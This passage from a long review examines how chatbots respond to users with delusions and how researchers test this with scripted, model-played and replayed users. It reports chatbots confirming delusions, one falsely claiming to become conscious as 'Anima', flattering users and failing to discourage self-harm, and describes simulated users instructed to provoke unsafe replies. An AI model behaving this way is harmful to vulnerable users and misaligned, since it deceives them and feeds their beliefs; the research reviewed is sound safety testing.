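ChatGPT already offers parts of this. OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18* says adults can choose extra safety settings, and Trusted Contact lets them name someone in advance, though it covers only possible self-harm. Users can also add personal instructions in ChatGPT's settings, but they can delete them just as easily when ill.

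The main difficulty with advance statements is that if the man becomes convinced that his sister is part of the plot, he will want to cancel his instructions, and the company will have to decide whether to let him. Delaying the cancellation by a day or two would protect him from a sudden impulse, but the GDPR lets people withdraw consent at any time and requires that withdrawing be as easy as consenting. In Europe, a statement that he couldn't immediately revoke would probably need a legal basis other than consent.

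Advance statements would also miss many people at risk, because someone who has never been ill has little reason to write one. Most of the affected patients in Bergson and colleagues' hospital records were in their first psychotic episode. A company could offer everyone a short version when they open an account, asking what they would like the chatbot to do if they seemed unwell. Many people would skip the question, but those who answered would have had a say before any flag, whether correct or mistaken.

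## How are vulnerable users simulated, and what have the tests found?

Companies need to test whether their chatbots respond as intended when a user seems unwell, preferably before release. Asking people with psychosis to try a chatbot that might encourage their delusions would be unethical. Such a test would also be hard to repeat, because conversations differ from person to person and even when the same person tries again. Researchers therefore simulate users, either by writing the user's messages in advance or by having a language model play the user. They can then test several chatbots with the same simulated user.

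A trait could make people more susceptible by leading them to write messages that draw worse replies, or by making the same reply do more harm. Simulations can provide evidence about the replies, because the chatbot under test is real. They can't show how much harm a reply does, because there is no person whose belief could change.

### Users who follow a script

*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso et al., 2025) introduced psychosis-bench, an early test of this kind. It has 16 cases, each with 12 user messages. The user starts out lonely, anxious or curious, develops an odd idea, becomes convinced of it and finally wants to act on it. In one case, the user notices repeating numbers and hears a hum at night that seems to match them. The user later says they need a "higher perspective" and then asks about tall buildings.

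The cases come in pairs that share a theme and the first three messages. In the explicit version, the user states the delusion and the harmful plan openly. In the implicit version, the user only hints at them. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the replies of eight chatbots:

| Measure | Range | Explicit cases | Implicit cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming the delusion | 0 (challenges it) to 2 (agrees or adds to it) | 0.76 | 1.07 |
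| Enabling harm | 0 (refuses) to 2 (fully complies) | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Suggesting professional or other support | 0 to 6 times per conversation | 2.89 | 1.55 |

All three differences were statistically significant. In 51 of the 128 conversations, the chatbot never suggested support in the last six replies, which were the ones scored for this. The chatbots also differed greatly. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.26 for confirming delusions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 1.34.

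Hints are harder for a chatbot to handle partly because people who are well write the same things. Most people who ask about tall buildings want to see the view, so the chatbot has to connect the question with the earlier messages. Real patients may be closer to the implicit cases, as Palaniyappan and Krishnadas's guarded patient was. But this comparison varies only how openly the user writes, so it doesn't show whether people with different habits of thought get different replies.

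Results by theme are weaker still, because each theme's figure comes from only two pairs of stories, and the stories also lead to different kinds of harm. The chatbots suggested support 3.16 times per conversation when the user had a romantic delusion, but 0.69 times when the user saw personal messages in ordinary events, the theme closest to aberrant salience.

There is little evidence that these cases are realistic, since Au Yeung, a clinician, wrote and validated them himself. The team also reports no comparison between GPT-4o-mini's scores and human ratings. Aquilina and colleagues later used the same three measures with a different model as the judge, and found substantial agreement with trained human raters (0.72 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect). The measures are therefore usable, but we don't know whether GPT-4o-mini applied them well.

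#### Thirty messages in thirty days

Twelve messages are few compared with the months of chatting in many reported cases. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, wrote a slower script of 30 messages, one for each day, and sent it to 15 models. The user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep. He begins by reasonably asking whether companies track his data. By day 10 he asks whether coordinated efforts target people like him, and over the next three days he wonders whether algorithms have influenced his friends, coworkers and family.

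Four psychology students rated whether each reply treated the messages as ordinary questions or as signs of a possible mental health problem. They agreed fairly well (0.76 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The table shows when each model first treated the user as possibly ill, and on how many days it advised him to use chatbots less or stop using them.

| Models | First day treated as possibly ill | Days with advice to cut back or stop |
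|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 5 and 6 | 23 and 24 |
| GPT-5.1 Instant and Thinking | 7 and 14 | 0 |
| GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four older Claude models | 21 to 26 | 0 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Never | 0 |

A chatbot can react too early. On day 3, the user has written only that he slept badly and kept thinking about being watched through his devices, which many healthy people could say. Sterna and colleagues call Claude Haiku 4.5's response premature because it told the user to leave before offering to help him check his fears against reality. The GPT-5.1 models, by contrast, recognized the problem but kept offering company even after the chatbot had become part of the delusion. The test can't show which approach would have helped, because the user's messages are scripted and don't change with the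 chatbot's replies.

Claude Sonnet 4 had the best scores of the eight models in psychosis-bench but was among the four that never recognized the problem in Sterna and colleagues' test. Psychosis-bench measures whether a chatbot confirms a delusion, and even its implicit cases move quickly toward a harmful act. Sterna and colleagues' simulated user drifts so slowly that each message resembles the one before. A model can evidently handle a sudden crisis and still miss a gradual one, so a good score on one script is weak evidence of general safety.

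A clinical psychologist on the team validated the script, which follows an established cognitive model of persecutory delusions. Each chatbot had only one conversation, so another run might give somewhat different dates. The test also had only one user, with no equally stressed and sleepless counterpart who was less inclined to see hidden intentions, so it can't isolate the effect of that habit.

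### One long history

*"AI Psychosis" in Context* (Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues, 2026) examines how a long conversation affects a chatbot's next reply. In September 2025, a researcher spent 116 turns playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that reality is a computer simulation. The chatbot, an early version of GPT-5, went along with him, took the name "Anima", claimed to be becoming conscious and helped him keep a log of evidence.

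The team then tested five other models, presenting this history as if it were their own conversation with Lee. Each model received none of the history, the first 50 turns or all 116 turns, followed by one of up to 16 test messages. In one message, Lee wants to stop his psychiatric medication, and in another he wants to cut himself off from his family. The tests produced 200 replies.

Human coders rated each reply from 0 to 3 on several behaviors, without knowing which model had written it. The risk score averages the ratings for four behaviors: accepting the delusion, adding to it, advising Lee to act on it and making misleading claims about AI, such as that the model is conscious. The safety score averages the ratings for efforts to test the belief against reality, show concern, suggest outside help and calm things down.

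| Model | Risk | Safety | Effect of a longer history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 | Already risky with no history (1.65) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 | Risk rose from 0.90 to 2.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.51 | 0.37 | Risk rose from 0.77 to 2.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 | Safety rose from 1.96 to 2.79 after 50 turns, then fell to 2.47 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 | Safety rose from 1.71 to 2.71 after 50 turns |

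The same conversation history made GPT-4o and Gemini less safe and Claude and GPT-5.2 safer. With no history, GPT-5.2 sometimes treated Lee's claims as metaphors. After 50 or more turns, it used his earlier statements as evidence that he was unwell. For example, he had called the chatbot the only part of reality he was certain of, and GPT-5.2 cited this as a warning sign. A short test would therefore have overestimated GPT-4o's safety and underestimated GPT-5.2's.

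Some of the riskiest replies contained good advice. Gemini urged Lee to keep taking his mood stabilizers, but on the grounds that they protected his ability to record glitches in the simulation. If Lee later decided that Gemini had misunderstood the simulation, he would have lost that reason to take them. When Lee asked for a letter explaining the simulation to his family, GPT-5.2 instead wrote one saying he was frightened and needed help.

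A person wrote Lee's half of the conversation and adapted it to the chatbot's replies, drawing on published cases and advice from psychiatrists who had treated similar patients. This is probably more lifelike than a fixed script. But Lee was the only simulated user, and the team collected only one reply to each test message at each conversation length. They repeated two of the tests five times. Claude's stance was the same in every repeat, while Grok encouraged a suicidal idea in four of the five and hedged in the other.

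Some of these models would also probably not have produced this conversation history themselves. If Claude Opus 4.5 had talked to Lee from the start, it might never have become Anima. The test usefully shows how a model recovers from another chatbot's mistakes, but it doesn't show how often the model would make those mistakes itself.

### Users played by a language model

In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the users, because having a researcher play every user would take too long for a large study. Their system, SIM-VAIL, combines five vulnerabilities (psychosis, mania, depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder and insecure attachment) with six aims, such as getting a belief confirmed or getting permission for something risky. Each of the 30 resulting users talked to each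 of nine chatbots three times, for 810 conversations of up to ten exchanges. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each conversation from 1 (no concerning behavior by the chatbot) to 10 (clearly harmful).

The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had obsessive-compulsive disorder. The user's aim also mattered. Chatbots did worse when users glorified their condition, wanted the chatbot to be their main support or planned something risky, and did best when users wanted reassurance. Ratings worsened as conversations went on, fastest with users who had psychosis or mania.

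Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest (best) average rating, 1.02, followed by GPT-5 at 3.02. Because Claude models had also played the users and done the rating, the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 again with GPT-5 in both roles. Its average rose to 1.90, which was still the lowest.

#### Healthy users and early corrections

Weilnhammer and colleagues also simulated psychologically healthy adults with the same six aims. Conversations with these simulated users had significantly lower ratings, so the chatbots behaved worse with the vulnerable users. But healthy users also give a chatbot fewer opportunities to fail. If someone wants agreement that their boss is unfair, the chatbot has no delusion to confirm. The comparison shows that something in the vulnerable profiles leads to worse replies, but not which part.

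The team then took about 500 conversations, found the first seriously concerning reply in each (a rating of 7 or more), and made the user's preceding message calmer. The chatbot's reply improved considerably. This suggests that some of the worsening over time came from the simulated users, who could push harder with each message.

In a separate experiment, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were also safer, by a modest 0.4 points or so on the ten-point scale, and the difference was still there five exchanges later. The result fits Mehta and colleagues' finding in real chat logs that a chatbot tends to keep endorsing a delusion once it has started. It also supports correcting a chatbot's mistakes early.

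#### Instructions to make the chatbot fail

Because the researchers told SIM-VAIL's simulated user to bring out failures, the ratings don't estimate how often chatbots harm people. The model playing the user planned messages that fit the profile and were likely to produce an unsafe reply, and it could end the conversation once it judged that it had succeeded. In one psychosis profile, it had to describe coincidences in a way that "invites the AI to treat them as meaningful or intentional".

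At least 518 of the 810 conversations (64%) contained a reply rated 7 or higher. In Sharma and colleagues' study of ordinary conversations with Claude, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. The figures aren't directly comparable because the studies used different chatbots and scales, but one would expect a gap that large between deliberate provocation and everyday use. Weilnhammer and colleagues call their results a "risk floor" because 30 profiles can't cover every way that people become ill. However, neither 64% nor any other figure from the test is a minimum rate of harm among real users. The researchers also say the system is for comparing chatbots, not for predicting risk to individuals.

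Other tests use similar instructions. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) gives its simulated users a hidden adversarial goal and instructions to write briefly, reveal things gradually and make an uneven effort. Five experts from the project rated how realistic the simulated users were. Such tests are good at finding chatbots' weaknesses, but they don't measure how often those weaknesses affect real users.

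#### How realistic were the users?

Weilnhammer and colleagues had 27 doctors rate messages from the simulated users. Of the 488 ratings, 44% were "reads as genuine", 36% were "broadly plausible" and 1% were "clearly artificial".

This is better evidence than most such studies offer, but the doctors saw only one message and one reply at a time, and judged whether they could imagine a real person writing the message to a chatbot. Each message could pass that test even if no patient would write all ten in that order. Most of the doctors didn't give a specialty, and none of those who did was a psychiatrist. The doctors often disagreed about how concerning the chatbot's reply was (the correlation between two doctors was 0.41), although they agreed slightly more with the automated rating (0.49).

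Aquilina and colleagues had two raters with clinical psychology training judge messages from the deluded users and from equally distressed users without delusions. Their ratings matched the intended level of distress well (0.81, where 1 is perfect), but matched only moderately on whether a delusion was present (0.57). Some of the supposedly delusional messages probably didn't seem delusional to a trained reader, or some of the others did. If so, the true effect of a delusion on the chatbots' replies could be larger than measured.

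### Users built from real posts

In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) based their simulated users on real people's Reddit posts rather than on invented characters. They found 1,166 users who had posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices or feeling unreal. The comparison group used forums on subjects such as cooking and physics and had never posted in the mental health forums. The researchers matched the two groups on how much they posted and how they wrote. They gave GPT-5-nano five posts by each person and told it to reply in that person's style. Each simulated user then talked to GPT-5 or to a small Llama or Qwen model for 34 turns, apparently 17 from each side.

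To check the imitation, the team compared word use in the simulated user's messages with word use in the real person's posts. The correlation was 0.75 to 0.80, compared with 0.61 to 0.70 for posts by a randomly chosen person from the same matched group. GPT-5-nano therefore reproduced some of the person's own word use. But matching someone's vocabulary doesn't require sharing their beliefs or reacting as they would, and the check didn't test for either.

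#### What DelusionScore measures

The outcome measure was DelusionScore, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely a text is to contain delusion-related language. Shimgekar and colleagues collected 3,000 Reddit posts, half from the forums on unusual experiences and half from the others, and used three quarters of them to train the classifier that produces the score. It classified about 93% of the remaining posts correctly and agreed with human ratings of messages in the simulated conversations 76% of the time.

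A classifier trained this way may learn to detect topic instead of delusion. People in a forum about feeling unreal often know that the feeling is a symptom, and a cook could have delusions about his neighbors. In the published examples, the remark "He got himself a fat paycheck" scores 0.45, higher than the 0.42 given to a user who keeps imagining a different life "that feels more real than this one." Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect topic, and that it measures language rather than belief.

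#### Rising scores

In conversations with GPT-5, the score of users built from the unusual-experience forums rose by 0.021 per turn, while the comparison group's score fell by 0.013. If a turn is one of the user's 17 messages, the first group's total rise was about a third of the scale. The results for Llama and Qwen were similar.

One robustness check casts doubt on the rise. When the team repeated the analysis without matching the two groups, the trend for GPT-5 was −0.001, essentially flat. Matching removed thousands of people from the comparison group but left the number from the unusual-experience forums at 1,166, so it isn't clear why their trend should depend on it. The team also obtained the two groups' conversations differently, because some in the comparison group were adapted from real people's chats with AI.

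Even a reliable rise could simply come from two language models building on each other's sentences. One was imitating a person who writes about unreality, and the other was responding to it. In one example, the simulated user imagines running a café, the chatbot calls the idea "almost like a calling", and the user gradually comes to feel that they are remembering the café. This resembles the amplification spiral, but two models would produce it even if no person were susceptible to such replies.

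#### Telling the chatbot the score

Shimgekar and colleagues ran the conversations again, but before each reply they told the chatbot the DelusionScore of the user's latest message and asked it to respond accordingly. This time the users' scores fell by 0.017 to 0.019 per turn, depending on the model. In the café example, the chatbot suggested that an idea can feel more certain simply because it keeps coming back, and the user gradually lost interest.

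This seems to conflict with Aquilina and colleagues' finding that having the chatbot assess whether the user was deluded didn't significantly reduce its confirmation of delusions unless it also wrote itself advice. However, Aquilina and colleagues scored the chatbot's replies, while Shimgekar and colleagues scored the simulated user's language. A model imitating a user may produce calmer language because the chatbot sounds calm, while a real person with a fixed delusion might argue or leave.

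It is also unclear whether the number itself helped. The instruction contains the words "delusion score", which could make a chatbot cautious whatever figure follows. Giving some chatbots a random score would have tested this. If random scores had worked as well, the chatbot would have needed only a general warning, not an inference about each user.

### How current are the results?

Most of these tests cover models from 2025 or earlier. The newest model mentioned above, GPT-5.5, rarely confirmed delusions in Aquilina and colleagues' simulations. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues tested other 2026 models by replaying real users' conversations. Claude Opus 4.7 endorsed delusions at a rate of 12.3%, Gemini 3.1 Pro at 32.1% and Grok 4.20 at 62.3%. None of these results covers the leading models of December 2026. Newer models did better than older ones from the same company in most of SIM-VAIL's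 comparisons, but the newer Grok did not, so assuming that the latest models are safe would be risky.

The tested version of a chatbot may also differ from the one people use. Researchers usually connect to a model through an API, a direct link for software developers, which leaves out the company's instructions, the chatbot's memory of earlier chats and any extra safety filters. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) is a rare exception. It uses 56 conversations of 20 turns to compare API replies with those from the ordinary chat interfaces. Memory could make a delusion worse and a filter could catch it, so an API test could understate or overstate the risk.

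### Did any test vary a habit of thought?

The table shows what each team changed from one simulated user or conversation to another, and how close this comes to a cognitive trait.

| Study | What differed | Closest thing to a cognitive trait | Check on the simulated user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Au Yeung and colleagues | Theme of the delusion; open or hinted wording | None | One clinician wrote and validated the cases |
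| Sterna and colleagues | Nothing, since there was one user | Growing suspicion of hidden intentions | A clinical psychologist validated the script |
| Nicholls and colleagues | Length of one user's history | None | A researcher wrote the messages, with advice from psychiatrists |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues | Type of vulnerability; aim | Several traits combined in the psychosis profile | Doctors rated single messages |
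| Aquilina and colleagues | Presence of a delusion; pace of distress | None | Two trained raters judged distress and delusion |
| Shimgekar and colleagues | Topic and style of five posts | None | Word use compared with the real person's |

SIM-VAIL comes closest to testing specific cognitive traits. Its simulated users with psychosis find personal meaning in neutral events, infer hidden intentions and settle on fixed interpretations when the evidence is unclear. These traits correspond roughly to aberrant salience, hypermentalizing and jumping to conclusions. But every user with psychosis has all three, along with paranoid experiences, and the healthy users have none. Separating the effects of the three traits would require eight versions of the same user, one for each combination of traits present or absent.

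*AI induced psychosis: a shallow investigation* describes another test, Spiral-Bench, in which a language model plays a curious and overeager "seeker" who eventually starts ranting about delusional beliefs. Overeager curiosity is more a disposition than a diagnosis, and it could describe someone who spends weeks on a mathematical theory with a chatbot. Comparing the seeker with a more skeptical character interested in the same subjects would show whether chatbots respond differently to overeager curiosity.

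Nicholls has proposed attachment as a predictor. In 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety*, he suggests that the more people like a chatbot and think of it as a being, the more weight they may give to what it tells them. His experiment couldn't test this because it simulated only one user, Lee, and measured the chatbots' replies, not trust in them.

A more basic limitation is that scripts can't test for a bias against disconfirmatory evidence, because this bias shows only in how a person reacts to contrary facts. A scripted user sends the same next message whether the chatbot agrees, objects or gives the number of a crisis line, so in effect every scripted user ignores all evidence against the delusion. Testing this bias would take two simulated users who hold the same belief with the same confidence, only one of whom becomes somewhat less sure when the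 chatbot makes a good point. A language model could play both users if it can keep up the difference for a whole conversation.

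## Can a language model stand in for a person with these traits?

Suppose a safety team instructs a language model to play a delusion-prone user and has it talk to a new chatbot. What the team can learn depends on which of four claims hold for the simulated user. Each is harder to support than the one before:

1. Its messages look like a real person's.
2. It has the intended trait.
3. Its beliefs change as a real person's would.
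4. Its results predict which chatbots harm real people.

A language model needs to produce little more than realistic user messages to test whether a chatbot gives bad replies, because a chatbot shouldn't endorse a delusion no matter who expresses it. To test whether delusion-prone people are easier to mislead, the model must also realistically simulate the trait and how the person's beliefs change.

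### Do the messages look real?

Judged one message at a time, a language model can often stand in for a person with these traits. The doctors who rated Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users seldom found a message clearly artificial. Studies of longer conversations have found clearer differences between simulated and real users. *TRACER* (2026) reports that with Gemini and Doubao models, a lack of typos, fillers and unfinished sentences revealed the simulation in 94% to 99% of cases. A small model trained to imitate users showed such signs far less often.

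Simulated users are also too polite and ask too many questions. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), they used polite phrases in 39.2% of their turns, compared with 19.9% for real users, and asked questions about twice as often. The number of turns and the length of messages were similar, so someone skimming the transcripts might miss the difference.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest comparison. It used a test in which simulated customers ask a chatbot for help with flights or orders, and had 451 people play the customers instead. The simulated customers tended to give all their information at once. When the chatbot made a mistake, they quietly tried something else, while people were more likely to object. On a scale where 100 means identical to people, the best of 31 simulators scored 76.0, while groups of people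 compared with one another scored 92.7. The people were also following written instructions, so role-playing alone doesn't explain the gap. More capable models weren't reliably better at playing the user.

This cooperativeness could distort a test of delusions in either direction. A simulated user who never objects may accept flattery too easily, which makes a sycophantic chatbot look more harmful than it is. The user may also accept a gentle correction that a real person with a delusion would reject.

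Simulators also have trouble matching the variety of real users' behavior. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) found a large gap between the behavior of 24 simulators and that of real users in coding and writing tasks. The simulators left out some of these users' behaviors and added others that the users didn't show.

Researchers often lack real conversations with psychiatric patients to compare with simulated ones. *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026) uses human actors as its standard because privacy rules make patients' conversations hard to obtain. A simulated patient could therefore pass by resembling an actor's idea of a patient. Using another language model to judge realism is also risky. *PSI-Bench* (2026), a test for simulated patients with depression, cites earlier work in which a model's ratings and experts'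 ratings moved in opposite directions.

### Does the simulated user have the trait?

A model can write convincing messages while playing a stereotype. *The Average Patient* (2026) tests for this by comparing patients simulated by 17 models with real people who had the same total score on a questionnaire. On a nine-item depression questionnaire, one real person may sleep badly and have lost interest in things, while another with the same total feels worthless and can't concentrate. The simulated patients mostly had every symptom at a middling level. Among those with fairly high totals, at least 99% reported all of the first eight symptoms, compared with 47% to 62% of real people with matching totals. Two answer sheets from the same model differed only one-ninth to one-third as much as two from real people.

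People pretending to be ill make this mistake less. In one study, healthy students feigned the after-effects of an injury to get a tuition discount. They answered "not at all" about 90% as often as injured students with the same total scores, while models playing injured students did so at most 37% as often. Only 39 students feigned, but the difference between them and the models is large.

*The Average Patient* doesn't include a delusions questionnaire, but the same tendency would distort a simulated PDI score. A model told only to play a "highly delusion-prone" person would probably answer yes to nearly every item with moderate conviction. The test would then miss people who reach a high total through a few intense, distressing ideas.

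Better instructions help somewhat. Adding a biography or telling the model that people differ did little to make its answers realistic, but giving the model a real person's answers to each item and letting it put those answers into words in an interview restored half to two thirds of the natural variation.

#### Answering like a careless thinker

Questionnaire answers are also easier to simulate than reasoning. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated people with 473 real adults on both questionnaires and reasoning problems. The reasoning problems resembled the bat-and-ball problem. One asks how much dirt is in a hole three feet deep, wide and long. Many people answer 27 cubic feet, but a hole contains no dirt.

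The models could play people with a high or low need for cognition on a questionnaire. The level Weatherhead and colleagues assigned to each simulated person explained 74% to 93% of the variation in scores. But on the reasoning problems, every simulated person in all four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 got every answer right, however unreflective the character was supposed to be.

Claude Sonnet 5 matched people better on average. On one of the two tests, it gave the tempting wrong answer 33.3% of the time, the same as people's rate after adjusting for those who had seen the problems before. But half of its simulated people got all four problems right, and only 20% got two or three right, compared with 73% of real people. Turning off the model's extended reasoning removed most of the tempting errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made one such error in 2,400 answers. Whether a simulated user can be careless therefore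 depends heavily on the model and how researchers set it up.

The simulated people also wrote about what they would do if a social media video contradicted medical advice about a drug. They planned to consult regulators and official guidance far more often than real people did, but a test of false beliefs needs users who sometimes don't check.

These results suggest that a model told to be delusion-prone might answer the PDI convincingly but still revise its explanation of Jenny's sleepless night as a careful reasoner would. Researchers should therefore give simulated users the reasoning tests as well as the questionnaires.

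#### Can researchers give a model a bias?

Some researchers have tried to use language models as stand-ins for people with these traits. *Inducing anxiety in large language models can induce bias* (2023) reports that anxiety-inducing prompts made some models more biased. Models can also reproduce well-known human errors on average, such as anchoring (relying too much on the first number one sees). But *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) found that models often failed to reproduce how mental load affects people's preference for the status quo, unless the instructions mentioned the biases. The models may have learned the textbook result without reasoning as people do.

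Milano and Marocco (2026), in *Modeling Pathology-Like Behavioral Patterns in Language Models Through Behavioral Fine-Tuning*, came closest to training a model to have a habit linked to delusions. They argue that a model told to act paranoid produces a caricature, partly because its safety training interferes with the role. Instead of describing a character, they trained two small models on 1,000 everyday situations to always pick the suspicious response, for example, that a neighbor who looks at your house is monitoring you. The models answered only with numbers during training, but afterward their sentence completions also shifted toward threat.

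This resembles hypermentalizing, but a model that always chooses suspicion is more extreme than most paranoid people, who are suspicious of only some things. Milano and Marocco tested the models with sentence completions and clinical questionnaires, which can't show whether the models would respond to a chatbot as a paranoid person would. Another approach adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs. In *Beyond Prompt* (2026), this approach produced more convincing simulations of patients with cognitive impairment than other methods did. It might also allow finer control over the strength of a trait.

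Models also have their own biases. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), every model tested gave conspiracy ratings that averaged above the neutral midpoint across ten scenarios. A simulated user meant to have no delusion-like tendencies might therefore not be a neutral comparison.

### Do its beliefs change as a person's would?

Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether language models can simulate how individual people update their beliefs. They asked 391 British adults for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs. For each topic, participants read three Reddit comments and then rated their view again on a five-point scale. Six language models each simulated every participant, using that person's age, personality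 scores, starting view and other details.

Five of the six models had no systematic bias in either direction, but they were often wrong about individuals, with average errors of 0.64 to 0.82 points. The sixth model's average error was 0.90 points. The models' stated views changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. Every model's rankings of how convincing the comments were had close to zero correlation with the matching person's rankings.

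The pattern of small, frequent changes matters for studying delusions because a model that shifts every simulated user slightly could get the average right but miss the few people who are strongly affected.

When the models had to guess a person's starting view from demographics and personality, all six failed to reproduce the final views. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which the errors from each round become the starting point for the next. A conversation about a delusion has many more rounds than this experiment did.

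None of the personality traits noticeably affected how the real participants' views changed, but agreeableness did have an effect when Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3-32B played those participants. The models seem to have reproduced a plausible stereotype about agreeable people that wasn't true of these participants. A simulation could just as easily show that delusion-prone users are more susceptible to sycophancy because the model was trained on text saying they are.

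#### When the instructions do the escalating

If a simulated user is told to escalate, any increase in its delusional language during a conversation may come from its instructions and not from the chatbot. Weilnhammer and colleagues openly told their simulated users to provoke failures. Shimgekar and colleagues gave theirs Reddit posts and no such goal, but they acknowledge that the prompts, or two models reinforcing each other, could still have influenced the trend in delusional language.

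Researchers can partly separate these causes by changing the chatbot while keeping the simulated user's instructions the same. If the user's delusional language increased by 30 points with an agreeable chatbot and 24 points with a neutral one, for example, the difference between the chatbots would account for only six of the 30 points. A stricter check would give the simulated user replies taken from someone else's conversation. If it escalates just as fast with these unrelated replies, it is following a plan.

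These checks would show whether the chatbot influenced the model playing the user, but not whether a person would react the same way. Pohl and colleagues mention research in which simulated people moved toward advice far more readily than real people did, so even a carefully measured influence on the model may be larger than the influence on a person.

### Replaying real conversations

The main alternative is transcript replay, in which researchers give a model a real user's past conversation and score its next reply. *DelusionEval*, which Moore and colleagues released in August 2026, uses 589 conversation histories from 18 people who had experienced delusions, most of them excerpts of about 20 messages. The model under test receives a history up to one of the user's messages and writes a reply. An LLM judge scores the reply, and the researchers then discard it. The next test uses the original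 conversation, including the original chatbot's reply, up to the user's following message.

Replay avoids two of the problems with simulated users because both the messages and their writers' traits are real, although nobody measured those traits.

The judge was GPT-5.1, which decided whether each reply showed a particular behavior. Moore and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.9% against the majority view of human raters, with moderate agreement after allowing for chance (0.57, where 1 is perfect). An appendix that covers only the chatbot behaviors used in the test gives GPT-5.1 a slightly higher accuracy, 79.8%, but lower agreement (0.51). That is too inaccurate to settle small differences between models, but the large ones are hard to explain by errors in judging:

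| Model | Endorses a delusion | Misrepresents itself as sentient | Discourages self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.2% | 13.9% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.9% | 24.2% | 52.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.3% | 27.3% | 47.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.1% | 50.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-4o | 36.7% | 45.4% | 30.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 62.3% | 66.2% | 37.4% |

Each column uses different excerpts, so the percentages are comparable only within a column. A single safety score could mislead. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, seldom endorsed delusions but almost never discouraged a suicidal user from self-harm. Newer, larger or longer-reasoning models weren't consistently better.

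With an extra 350 messages from the same conversation, GPT-5.4's rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. Delusional content also increased with longer histories. The increase remained after Moore and colleagues accounted for how often the earlier replies had shown the same kind of behavior, so copying doesn't fully explain it. The standard excerpts are short, partly because longer ones are hard to anonymize, so the main results probably understate what happens late in a very long conversation.

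#### What replay leaves out

Eighteen people can't represent everyone who might be affected, and the self-harm column in the table rests on excerpts from only six of the eighteen. Moore and colleagues repeated their main comparisons with each person left out in turn, and the direction of the results never changed, so no single person was responsible for them. This check doesn't show how the models would respond to other kinds of people.

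The researchers also chose excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly, which makes later models look better than they are. A chatbot's replies vary, so if someone picks its worst ones and has it answer the same messages again, the new replies will usually be better. The original replies contained delusional content 86.2% of the time, compared with 50.3% when GPT-4o answered the same messages again and 15.6% for GPT-5.4. GPT-4o had written most of the original replies that came from a known model. So about half of the apparent improvement from the original replies to GPT-5.4 appears without using a newer model. Some of that half may also be because the test lacked features of the ordinary ChatGPT service, such as memory.

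The most important limit of replay for predicting susceptibility is that the user can't react to the new replies. If GPT-5.4 writes a reply that would have made the person stop and call a friend, the next message still comes from someone who never read it. Replay therefore measures how a chatbot treats people who are already in trouble, but not whether better treatment would have changed their minds.

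Replay could still help test one part of the trait question. Researchers could ask a larger group of heavy users, affected and unaffected, to donate their chats and complete the PDI. If chatbots gave worse replies to high scorers' messages than to other users' messages on the same subject, the trait would be affecting the replies people get. A separate experiment would have to test whether high scorers are also more affected by the same reply.

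### Do the results predict which chatbots harm people?

Nobody appears to have tested this directly as of December 2026. To do so, researchers would rank chatbots using simulated users and then compare the ranking with how often each chatbot's real users came to harm.

There is also some agreement between different tests, though this is weaker evidence. In tests with Weilnhammer and colleagues' simulated users and with Nicholls and colleagues' invented user, Lee, a Grok model had the worst results, and recent Claude and GPT models were among the safest. The same was true of delusional content in *DelusionEval*, which uses messages from real people. Simulated users may therefore be good enough to identify a chatbot that readily endorses delusions. But all three tests score the chatbot's replies, so similar results don't show that the tests predict harm to users.

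Research on other uses of chatbots gives reasons for caution. Zhou and colleagues found that a chatbot looked more successful with simulated customers than it was with people. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs* (2024) describes a study in which 1,298 members of the public worked through medical scenarios. The language models did well on their own, but people who used them were no better than a control group at deciding what kind of care to seek.

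An effect on people can also be smaller than we would expect from the transcripts. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants found AI advisers more trustworthy and convincing than human ones, but they made similar decisions about donating money whether an AI, a person or no one advised them.

### How could researchers validate a simulated user?

Researchers could compare simulated users with real people on a harmless task, using people the builders of the simulation have never seen. For delusion-proneness, the procedure might have four steps:

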